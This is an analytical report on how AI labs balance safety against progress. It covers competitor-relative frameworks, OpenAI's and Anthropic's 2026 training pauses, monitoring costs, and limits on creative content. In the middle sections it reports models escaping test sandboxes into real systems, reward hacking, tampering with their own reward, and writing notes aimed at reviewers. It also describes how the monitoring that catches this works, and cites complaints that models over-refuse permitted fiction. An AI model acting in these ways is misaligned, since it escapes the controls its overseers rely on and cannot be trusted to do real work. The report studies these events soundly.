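The conditions partly address this objection. If every lab had the same clause and stayed more protective than the rival it was responding to, two careful labs could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other. But the least careful developer would still influence everyone's standards, and OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions hold. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

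OpenAI's reasoning is much stronger for some dangers than for others. If a rival's unprotected model already gives criminals detailed help with hacking, refusing the same help at OpenAI mainly inconveniences honest users, because the criminals can use the rival's model. But if the worry is that a model will act against its instructions, a rival's badly behaved model adds a second source of accidents without making OpenAI's model any safer. GPT-6.1's problems were of this second kind, so a rival's careless release would have been a poor reason to release GPT-6.1.

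In February 2026, Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to remove a commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the world could end up less safe. The least careful developers would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. This resembles the argument for racing that Carlsmith examines, and it has the same weakness, because expecting rivals to rush can encourage them to do so.

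The change also moved Anthropic away from Stelling and colleagues' standard that companies commit to pausing development or deployment when they cannot achieve sufficient controls. Stelling and colleagues had already found in 2025 that some companies' commitments seemed to have weakened without clear justification. Anthropic explained its change, which is better than dropping the promise quietly, and a promise it expected to break under pressure would have given false reassurance. But employees and outsiders lost a clear rule they could hold the company to.

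### How far the rules bind

The frameworks commit companies to rather little on paper. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%, which means that much of the shortfall came from not adopting commitments a competitor had already made.

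Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. None scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. The scores are based on written commitments, which may differ a good deal from what the companies do.

In 2026, some companies went further than such loose wording required. OpenAI paused training in August when it only suspected that Astra was at the Critical level, and it later gave up a major release weeks before the planned date. Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon. These decisions count against the view that voluntary frameworks are purely for show. But the companies may have acted out of fear of another security incident, which would have had the same effect without any framework.

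The same year also showed how much control the companies keep over their own rules. OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level, which triggers a halt to development, at the same time as it cleared the model for release. It had restarted its largest training run four days earlier. By then, a formal halt would have stopped little. The company had already done much of its waiting before the announcement, but it chose when to make the finding that triggers the rule.

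Companies can also change the rules while applying them, as OpenAI was doing in August when it assessed Astra. By the time Anthropic told investors in November that it had met its threshold for AI research, it had already dropped its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did.

A lab can also avoid a safety requirement by defining a model as outside its scope. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report because, it said, the model was not a frontier model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that such decisions showed the limits of voluntary commitments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that OpenAI's new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models given extra training for a particular purpose), though he was happy overall that OpenAI had updated the document.

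Legislation makes some of these promises enforceable. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that violates its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal obligations, but OpenAI (2026) explained in May that its *Preparedness Framework* includes practices that go beyond them. Courts may have to decide how far the law applies to those practices. They would also find it hard to penalise a company for using discretion its framework openly reserves, such as OpenAI's right to adjust its requirements after a rival's release.

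## Compute, time and paused training inside labs

Safety work at a frontier lab shares computers, engineers and a schedule with capability research. Labs can rarely add chips or staff within weeks, so in the short run a new safety requirement takes resources from other work.

In April 2026, Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also temporarily left the training teams to work on safeguards. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

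Money helps least with the schedule, because a lab can't finish testing a model before it has trained it. If staff find a problem during testing, they have to fix it and test again, which delays the lab even if it has idle chips.

### OpenAI's slowdown in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, some of the models escaped their closed-off environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI immediately halted inference (running a trained model to produce output) on its research computers wherever a frontier model could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a limited, more secure way of running code. Staff then reviewed the workloads one at a time, and some could resume only after further changes.

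The two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which covered some of Astra's training, gave staff time to extend the monitoring and to test their research environments for weaknesses by attacking them. Smaller-scale training then continued under stricter controls. After OpenAI found on 7 August that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, it required its strictest security for all work with the model.

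OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The company's posts don't give a start date, but the hold lasted at least ten days, since OpenAI announced it on 18 August. GPT-6 Astra came out in September. On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, so some exploratory work waited longer than the largest run. Researchers often test new ideas in small runs, so the delay may have most affected research that was furthest from becoming a product.

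It is unclear how late Astra was, because OpenAI said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release but gave no original date. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the pause would affect later releases. OpenAI likewise said that the larger runs it held back were for future versions of Astra. Much of the lost time may therefore have delayed those versions.

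OpenAI has not quantified how much the slowdown set back its research. Safety and alignment work moved to the more secure environments first, so capability researchers with paused workloads had to wait for those projects to move as well as for changes to their own.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. Toner argued that pacing should give a lab enough time to meet a safety standard rather than impose a fixed delay. OpenAI came close to this with its largest run, which restarted once the new requirements were in place. Such a standard guards better against restarting too early, but researchers can't plan around it, and the people who judge whether the lab has met it are under pressure to say yes. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought the effort looked genuine. Freedman expected that how long it lasted would depend on market pressure and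 on how hard alignment is to verify.

### What monitoring costs

The pause ended, but the monitoring that OpenAI expanded during it still uses computing power every day. A detector inspects the model's internal activity for every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. The detector passes anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's reasoning and its whole sequence of actions. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

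OpenAI estimates that all this uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, though the figure varies a good deal between workloads. As an invented example, suppose the detector adds 5% to the compute used by every session and flags one session in 20, and investigating a flagged session takes three times as much compute as running it did. The overhead is then 0.05 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.20, or 20%. False alarms therefore use up compute as well as people's time. If they raised the share of flagged sessions to one in ten, the overhead would rise to 35%.

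With a fixed computing budget, the overhead reduces the amount of useful inference. If m is the share of useful inference that the lab monitors, then

useful inference = 1 / (1 + 0.2m)

as a fraction of what the lab could run without monitoring. If the lab monitors everything, m is 1 and useful inference falls to 1/1.2, or about 83%. Work that used to take ten weeks on the same chips takes twelve. If it monitors half, the figure is 1/1.1, or about 91%. The Next Web points out that OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its total compute it monitors, so outsiders can't calculate the actual loss.

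The effect on training is smaller, because only part of a reinforcement learning run is inference. The model first attempts tasks, which is inference, and the lab then uses the results to update the weights. If attempts take 60% of a run's computing power, monitoring them adds 0.6 × 20% = 12% to the computing power the run needs. The same amount of computing power then supports about 89% as much training (1/1.12). Pretraining, the first stage of training, involves no attempts at tasks, so monitoring adds little to it.

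Over a year, permanent monitoring can use more computing power than a two-week pause in training. The pause takes up about 4% of the year, while monitoring all inference uses 17% of a fixed compute budget, equivalent to nearly nine weeks. The 4% figure probably overstates the computing power lost in the pause, because a lab can use the chips from a halted run for tests, small experiments or paying customers, though it can't recover the two weeks of lost time.

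An OpenAI spokesperson said the 20% reflects internal research and that the company would not pass the cost on to customers. OpenAI has since also begun monitoring customers' use of Astra for unauthorised actions, which the August estimate doesn't cover.

### What Anthropic paused

In August, while OpenAI was slowing down, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report and said that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held. On 31 August it disclosed that it had paused some work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) covered the disclosure alongside OpenAI's pause. Some of Anthropic's training environments had been paused the whole time. Anthropic's two statements are compatible, because it had paused only particular kinds of training, but anyone who had read only the first would have thought that nothing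 had stopped.

The table lists the interruptions that Anthropic has disclosed for 2026.

| Start | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| February | Reinforcement learning for Claude Mythos Preview, which went back to an earlier saved version | Three days of training discarded |
| April | Changes to the environments used for reinforcement learning | About a month |
| April | Development of most new product features | Until teams met their security criteria, mostly by early summer |
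| 23 July | Tests of models' hacking abilities | Briefly inside the company; outside tests had resumed by 31 August |
| After the July incidents | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August |
| November | Pretraining of the next frontier model | At least six weeks, until January |

A reinforcement learning environment is a set of tasks with their tools and scoring rules. If the scoring is flawed, the model can learn to collect the reward without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. Both companies have pointed to these environments as a source of the summer's problems (Fortune, 2026). In February, Anthropic noticed Mythos Preview writing notes to a "reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that had never mentioned one. The company went back to a version of the model that predated the habit, and it changed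 the environments.

By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them, and a person had to decide what to do about each one its automated system flagged. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which can teach a model to hide its real reasoning. During the April freeze, staff rebuilt the flagging system and flagged over 10% of the environments in use. This work was limited more by people's attention than by chips. Even after the rebuild, reviewers sometimes dismissed real flaws as false alarms.

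Anthropic halted all hacking tests in July after three incidents in which Claude models got unauthorised access to real computer systems. It stopped the tests on the day it began reviewing the records. This safety measure delayed safety research, as one also did at OpenAI. Outside testers of Anthropic's unreleased models lost at most 39 days, and their work became slower afterwards. Anthropic now asks them to check that each task can be solved, to have the model try to break out of the test environment beforehand, and to monitor every run.

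Anthropic's November delay postponed pretraining for a whole generation of models so that the company could improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment. It also began moving more than 100 technical employees from training and inference teams to projects that include alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). The company also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

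Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no specific incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company announced it 11 days after its record stock market debut. New shareholders would not usually welcome a later product, so the timing is some evidence that the safety motive was real. It isn't conclusive, because a reputation for caution also helps Anthropic recruit staff and win customers.

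Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes accepts near-term losses to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances dictate its choice in ways that are not obvious from outside.

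### The superalignment pledge and safety's share of resources

In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known promise of resources for safety when it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new "superalignment" team. The team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people.

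The pledge was smaller than it sounded, because it was a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If OpenAI had 100 units then, the team was due 20, which would be only 2% of the total once the company had 1,000. OpenAI also did not say clearly how it would spread the computing power over the four years.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after it was formed, as both leaders left. Leike wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". That month, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. He cited about half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team, and their account agrees with what Leike said publicly.

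In August 2024, Altman described the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the whole company. The original commitment was for research on one long-term problem, whereas this version could include testing products and filtering harmful requests. Under a broad enough definition, it would also include monitoring. If OpenAI monitored all its inference at a 20% overhead, monitoring would take up 0.2/1.2, or about 17%, of its inference compute. The company could then come close to 20% of inference compute without doing any alignment research.

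More recent statements don't show how much of their effort the labs devote to safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and explaining the risks of AI, but he gives no number. The transfer of more than 100 employees shows a change in priorities. An outsider would need to know how many people were already working on safety and how many remained on the training teams to calculate safety's share of the staff. That share would also depend on whether the lab counts work such as repairing training environments as safety.

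### Where safety work improves the product

Amodei describes Anthropic's aim as showing that a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have still conceded that safety and capability sometimes conflict. In its August post, Anthropic describes pacing within a company as putting safety ahead of speed "when the two are in tension". OpenAI's Altman said that getting safety right mattered more than "any company's momentum", and in his September essay, Amodei calls for slower progress in capabilities.

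Safety and usefulness conflict least when labs repair training environments. A coding model that learns to pass its tests without solving the problem will probably also give customers code that looks finished but doesn't work. Some of the environments that Anthropic flagged in April contained broken tasks, and training on those wastes computing power regardless of its effect on safety.

Anthropic also tested what happens without such repairs by training a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its closed-off environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. It also gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. The experiment used only flawed environments, so a normal training mix with a few of them would presumably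 do less damage. But it is good evidence that cheating in training can lead to much worse behaviour elsewhere.

Alignment can also make a model more useful. OpenAI tested how Astra reacted when an automatic reviewer blocked one of its actions, and the model never tried to get around the block. A customer who leaves an AI agent working unattended for hours has good reason to want this behavior.

Other measures mostly take time. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks and tasks with no apparent connection to hacking. In ChatGPT or Codex, a user may be able to review the action and continue, but when software uses the model directly, the task stops. OpenAI hopes that future models will be so well aligned that they never set off its monitors for misaligned actions, but the monitors would still use computing power.

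Such measures prevent harm, which can include lost research time. OpenAI believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If so, using them in research as well might have spared the company much of the summer's disruption. This is the best argument that safety and progress go together, but it holds only over months or years, because a researcher whose experiment is waiting for a secure environment still loses time that week.

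### Late launches and lost computing power

Some people argue that capability teams resent a delayed launch more than a cut in their computing power. A team with 10% fewer chips can drop its least promising experiments, and nobody outside notices. But if a launch is delayed, a rival may release something similar first and get the credit. For a lab eight weeks ahead of its nearest competitor, a two-week delay cuts that lead by a quarter.

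Amodei argues that Anthropic can do more to improve other companies' safety practices when it is ahead, though he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. On this view, a late launch reduces the company's influence over safety as well as its sales. Mowshowitz replies that a company can still set an example from second place, as Amodei admits.

The evidence about the teams themselves is indirect. Both companies arranged their slowdowns in ways that limited the effect on products close to release or already on sale. Altman said during the August pause that OpenAI still expected to ship new models soon, and Anthropic's November delay left its existing models available. This suggests that launches matter a great deal to the people in charge, though the need to satisfy customers and investors would be enough to explain that. OpenAI doesn't always put launches first, since it shelved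 GPT-6.1 Astra in September.

The argument is also less convincing for researchers who have no product to launch. In 2024 Leike complained about a lack of computing power, which the superalignment team needed to run its experiments. A capability researcher with an untested idea probably also needs chips long before there is anything to release.

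## Creative generation: what labs have held back and why

Since at least 2019, safety concerns have led developers to hold back systems that write, draw and speak. In the best-known cases, the company limited the release but continued the research, and someone else soon released something similar to the public. The caution still had a point, because some of the harms these companies feared then occurred on their rivals' products.

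### Text, images and voices

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text in fairly convincing prose. The company published a paper and a small version but withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion weights, because it feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others and write spam. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November. By then two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had trained and published their own copy, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

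Outside researchers waited nine months for the largest version of GPT-2, while OpenAI continued its own work, which led to the much larger GPT-3 in 2020. OpenAI's partners used the delay to study whether readers believed the model's articles and whether extremists could adapt it. In November 2019, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The fear of misuse looks exaggerated for GPT-2, though later models are much better at the same tasks.

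In May 2022, Google announced Imagen, which generated realistic pictures from written descriptions. Google published the method but released neither the code nor a public demonstration, because it was worried about misuse and about the training data. Part of that data came from LAION-400M, a collection scraped from the web that contained pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. That August, the startup Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download. It was trained on images from a later LAION collection. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford's Internet Observatory reported that this collection included over a thousand confirmed images of child sexual abuse.

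So Google was right to worry about the data, but withholding Imagen did not keep a model with the same problem from the public. Academic researchers lost little, because they could examine the inner workings of Stable Diffusion. Google probably wouldn't have offered that access to Imagen even if it had launched it as a product.

Misuse of voice cloning was easier to foresee. Meta announced Voicebox in June 2023 and said it could imitate a voice from a two-second recording. It published a paper but withheld the model and its code because of the risk of misuse. In March 2024 OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, which needed 15 seconds of speech, and limited it to a small group of partners. Doctors in Rhode Island used it to help a young patient who had lost fluent speech to a brain tumour, recreating her voice from a video she had recorded for a school project.

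OpenAI said that imitating people's voices carried serious risks, especially in an election year. But the startup ElevenLabs had been selling voice cloning since early 2023. Two months before OpenAI's announcement, a political consultant had used a fake of President Biden's voice to discourage people in New Hampshire from voting in a primary. OpenAI could not have prevented this by withholding its model, because the consultant didn't need it. Most patients who wanted their voices back could also use other companies' tools.

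### Google's early chatbots and Character.AI

In January 2020 Google researchers described Meena, a chatbot that could talk about almost anything. Google decided not to offer a public demonstration until it had looked further into safety and bias. Two of Meena's creators, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, kept working on its successor, LaMDA, and pressed for a release. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2023 that executives repeatedly turned them down, partly because the chatbot did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness.

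The research went on, and Google presented LaMDA in 2021. But De Freitas and Shazeer left that year and founded Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters. Shazeer later said large companies faced too much "brand risk" to launch anything fun, which suggests Google was protecting its reputation as well as its users.

Waiting hurt Google both competitively and financially. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google had to rush out its own chatbot, Bard, a few months later. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed Character.AI's technology and brought that company's two founders back to Google.

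The harm that followed at Character.AI supports Google's original caution. In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of the characters, died by suicide. Other families also sued over the deaths of children. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, and in January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle several of the suits. Futurism reported in October 2026 that Character.AI, once valued at over $1 billion, had announced bankruptcy.

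A settlement does not establish that the chatbot caused a death, but Google had good reason to think that a chatbot people treat as a companion needed more work. Its refusal to launch the product did not delay public release until that work was done. Instead, the product moved to a small company with fewer resources for safety. If Google had launched it, children might have been better protected, or the product might simply have reached many more of them.

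### ChatGPT's adult mode

In 2025 OpenAI tried to loosen its limits on erotica. In February it said that people should be able to create with its models "without arbitrary restrictions", but ChatGPT still declined to write explicit sex scenes. In August Sam Altman said on a podcast that the company had resisted adding a "sex bot avatar", even though it would "juice growth". Two months later he announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults, and 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality* recalled his podcast remark.

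Altman compared OpenAI's plan to allow erotic content to society's treatment of R-rated films (Fortune, 2025). Money was probably also a motive. Zilan Qian, a fellow at Oxford University, told Fortune that erotic content would bring OpenAI "quick money" because the company was earning little from subscriptions. The plan covered only text. A spokesperson described the result as smut rather than pornography, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

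OpenAI first scheduled the launch for December 2025, then moved it to the first quarter of 2026 to give itself time to improve its age checks. In early March it postponed the launch again, without a new date, to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users". On 26 March it confirmed that it had put the project on hold indefinitely.

OpenAI introduced its council of eight outside experts on wellbeing and AI only hours before Altman announced the erotica plan. The company had already told the council that it would go ahead when every member objected at a briefing in January, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. They thought that erotica could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find a way to access it. One member, thinking of users who had killed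 themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, warned of a "sexy suicide coach".

OpenAI estimates a user's age from how the person uses ChatGPT. At one point the system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. With around 100 million under-18s using ChatGPT each week, that would have given about 12 million of them access to erotica, though many would never have asked for it. The *Financial Times* later reported an error rate of more than 10%. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) takes this to mean that the system could misclassify one user in ten. That would include adults mistaken for children, so the two figures may not measure the same thing. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system is foolproof.

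A stricter cut-off would let in fewer minors but shut out more adults. As an invented example, suppose it mistook 2% of 100 million minors for adults and 15% of 800 million adults for minors. Two million minors would still get in, and 120 million adults would have to prove their age or go without access.

OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and its engineers found this harder to reverse reliably than they expected. When they trained on datasets that included sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios, including bestiality and incest, which were difficult to filter out. The company also struggled to allow erotica while reliably blocking child sexual abuse and nonconsensual scenes. The permitted and forbidden material share most of their vocabulary, so a filter has to distinguish them by who the characters are and whether they consent. Teaching a model to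 make such distinctions would be useful well beyond erotica, and if OpenAI stopped working on it, that is probably the most valuable research lost in this case.

OpenAI employees raised concerns about ChatGPT's planned adult mode, including compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme content and the loss of real relationships. Some also asked how the product fitted OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity. One person reportedly left the company over the plans, according to heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*.

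Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, had opposed adult mode, and OpenAI dismissed her in January. TechSpot, citing the *Journal*'s sources, reports that a male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination. She told the *Journal* that the allegation was "absolutely false", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. The timing raises suspicion, but neither it nor any public evidence shows which account is right.

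Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with a "relatively small upside". They had also just seen xAI's chatbot Grok produce illegal sexual images of children, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution*.

### Safety or a change of plan?

OpenAI said it shelved adult mode because it wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding about a product. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) reports that the company also cited a lack of hard data on the effects.

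The competing explanation is that OpenAI was cutting distractions. It closed Sora, its video generator, the same week and was also scaling back shopping inside ChatGPT. Executives called such projects "side quests", and investors preferred a "super app" that would combine ChatGPT with coding assistants. In *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026), Gus Hurwitz of the University of Pennsylvania told Axios that he would look at the retreat first as "a pure business decision", like the closure of Sora. He also thought it was a bad time to unsettle potential investors. Jessica Ji of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, pointed instead to growing public pressure over children's safety and mental health.

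The order of events favours Hurwitz's explanation for the final decision. OpenAI knew in January that its whole council objected, and it still intended to launch. It also knew about the age errors before late March. When it postponed the launch in early March, its main stated reason was that other work mattered more.

But the safety problems had made the product much less attractive as a business. OpenAI needed better age checks and filters before it could sell the product, and it faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. That week it told investors that the suits were among the top risks to its business. AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) also notes a federal inquiry into how chatbots affect children. Investors who worry about such lawsuits are worrying about harm, even if only because it could cost the company money. Safety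 probably explains why OpenAI missed its December date, and business priorities probably explain why it gave up in March instead of trying for June.

Film-makers lost a creative tool when Sora closed, but cost is enough to explain the closure without safety concerns. Sora used a great deal of computing power for the revenue it brought in.

Adult mode had not returned by September, when Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that ChatGPT still restricted erotica and that OpenAI had set no launch date. Meanwhile, OpenAI used age estimation to tighten limits for teenagers. Bonifacic's *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* (2026) reports that in August the company began rolling out a teen version with tighter limits on violence and on explicit sexual or graphic content, and tried to enrol teenagers in it automatically.

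Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, calls the teen version an admission that OpenAI can switch off harmful features for adults and chooses not to. That may be fair for features that encourage overuse, but it is a poor argument about fiction, since a violent novel unsuitable for a 13-year-old may be good reading for an adult. An adult novelist whom the system mistakes for a teenager now also gets the stricter rules.

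### What the models may write

The most detailed public rules on fiction come from OpenAI's Model Spec, its description of how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) sorts disallowed content into three groups:

- Prohibited: sexual content involving minors, which the model must never produce, in fiction or otherwise.
- Restricted: material such as working instructions for weapons or drugs. A fictional setting makes no difference.
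- Sensitive: erotica, extreme gore and depictions of illegal or non-consensual sex. The model may produce these where the context makes them appropriate, for example in scientific, historical or artistic work.

Under these rules, a thriller writer can have a character cook methamphetamine, but the model must leave out the quantities and temperatures. Readers rarely need those details, so omitting them does little harm to the story.

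The rule on erotica is harder to apply. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, and the correct response is a story with sexual tension but no explicit detail. A short story is presumably artistic, yet the artistic exception doesn't cover this one, and the document contains no example of an explicit scene that would qualify. A novelist can still ask the model to translate explicit text they supply or correct its grammar, as long as the model adds no new disallowed material. OpenAI reasons that this adds little risk because the user already has the text.

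OpenAI acknowledged in the same document that many users and developers had wanted a "grown-up mode" since 2024. It said it was exploring ways to allow erotica and gore in age-appropriate settings, while still ruling out sexual deepfakes and revenge porn.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including minimising harm and supporting human agency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in practice.

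A model can also refuse work that the rules allow. A thread on OpenAI's user forum, *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, accuses the company of "sterilizing art" through such refusals. One thread can't show how often this happens, but the complaint is plausible because a model has to guess whether a violent or sexual scene serves a story. Separately, training may make a model's writing less varied, which could affect stories that break no rule.

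Anthropic and Google draw similar lines. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 bans sexually explicit content, including erotic chat. Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement for crime fiction. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, it tells the model to weigh the value of a realistic crime story against the chance that somebody could use the details to do harm. Google's guidelines for its Gemini app rule out erotica and gratuitous violence, whether real or fictional, although its broader policy on generative AI allows for artistic exceptions.

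### Grok and the companies that said yes

Elon Musk's company xAI made the opposite choice in 2025, when it gave Grok a "companion mode" with a highly sexualised anime character called Ani. Fortune (2025) cites this as a sign of the demand for such chatbots. xAI later faced worldwide condemnation after people used Grok to make fake sexual images of real people, including children. Axios reports that after xAI issued a fix, users could still make sexualised images of people without their consent.

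Grok's record is strong evidence for limits on images of real people, because those images harm the people they depict whether or not the user is an adult. It is much weaker evidence for limits on written fiction. OpenAI planned to offer only text, and an erotic story about two invented characters harms nobody outside the conversation. Companion chatbots such as Character.AI provide better evidence against OpenAI's plan, because a vulnerable user can become dangerously attached to one over weeks or months. A single explicit scene in a novel involves little of that risk. OpenAI could in principle allow such scenes and still refuse to play a user's lover, but it would have to tell the two apart even when a user gradually turns a story into a relationship.

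Adults who want AI erotica have plenty of other suppliers. Fortune cites a study by the investment firm Ark Invest, which found that AI platforms for adult content grew from 1.5% to 14.5% of a market once dominated by OnlyFans in a year. Tracey Follows, a futurist, told Axios that the big companies' retreat would open the market to smaller, more entrepreneurial firms. Those firms may check ages less carefully than OpenAI would have, which would repeat the problem of Google and Character.AI.

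Axios also raises the possibility that the large labs' absence from AI erotica could slow progress in other areas of technology. Adult entertainment companies were early users of online payment and pushed for faster video transmission, and other industries later benefited from both. But small companies did much of that work, and their successors can build on open-weight models without OpenAI's permission. Romance novelists can use the same models for scenes that ChatGPT won't write, though they may get weaker prose.

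## Whether safety training makes models less creative

When a chatbot refuses to write a scene, as ChatGPT does with explicit sex, the reason is usually a safety rule, although these rules sometimes block harmless requests. There is much weaker evidence that safety training also makes chatbots write every scene in much the same way, though people often blame it for both problems. The sameness mostly develops while a developer is turning a raw model into a chat model.

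The editors of *I Am Code*, a 2023 book of AI poetry, thought that poems got worse as models received more safety training. *Creativity Has Left the Chat: The Price of Debiasing Language Models* (2024) attributed a loss of creativity to debiasing.

### From a base model to a chat model

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word of a text. The resulting base model can continue a story in almost any style, but it follows instructions unreliably. If you ask it for a poem about coffee, it may continue with a list of other poem topics. Developers usually turn it into a chat model in three steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers written by people or other models. The second is preference tuning, and the third is reinforcement learning, often on maths or coding problems with checkable answers.

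The first two training steps typically include safety examples, such as polite refusals to explain how to build a bomb, alongside examples of good code, recipes and stories. Any of the three steps can reduce variety. A model trained to imitate only a few writers picks up their habits, and a model trained on raters' preferences may settle on whatever most raters like.

### A measure of variety

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, used a common measure. They gave a model the same prompt many times and converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Then they compared every pair of answers:

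variety = 1 − average similarity of all pairs

Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose a model writes three stories. Two are about lighthouse keepers and have a similarity of 0.9. The third is about a bank robbery and has a similarity of 0.3 with each of the others. The average similarity is (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.5, so variety is 50%. If the third story were also about a lighthouse keeper, with a similarity of 0.9 to both others, variety would fall to 10%.

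The measure doesn't distinguish useful variety from nonsense. A base model that wanders off the subject gets a high score for it.

### Where variety falls

The best evidence comes from open models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Zhang and colleagues had one such family, Tulu 3, continue poems. Variety was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference tuning. About 70% of the loss therefore occurred during supervised fine-tuning.

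When a model loses variety in its output depends on the training data. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared two versions of Olmo 3 in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* Both versions went through the same three training steps, but with different data. One imitated reasoning examples from only two other models. Averaged over 15 tasks, it lost 62% of the base model's variety during fine-tuning and almost nothing afterwards. The other learned from a wider range of sources, and lost 38% during fine-tuning and another 23% during preference tuning. Both ended up with a little over a third of the original variety. The data may not explain the whole difference in timing, because the second version started from a fine-tuned copy of the first.

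Karouzos and colleagues estimated that 16 attempts at a short story by the base model contained the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories, compared with about 2.6 for the finished models. Word choice, however, became more varied over the same training.

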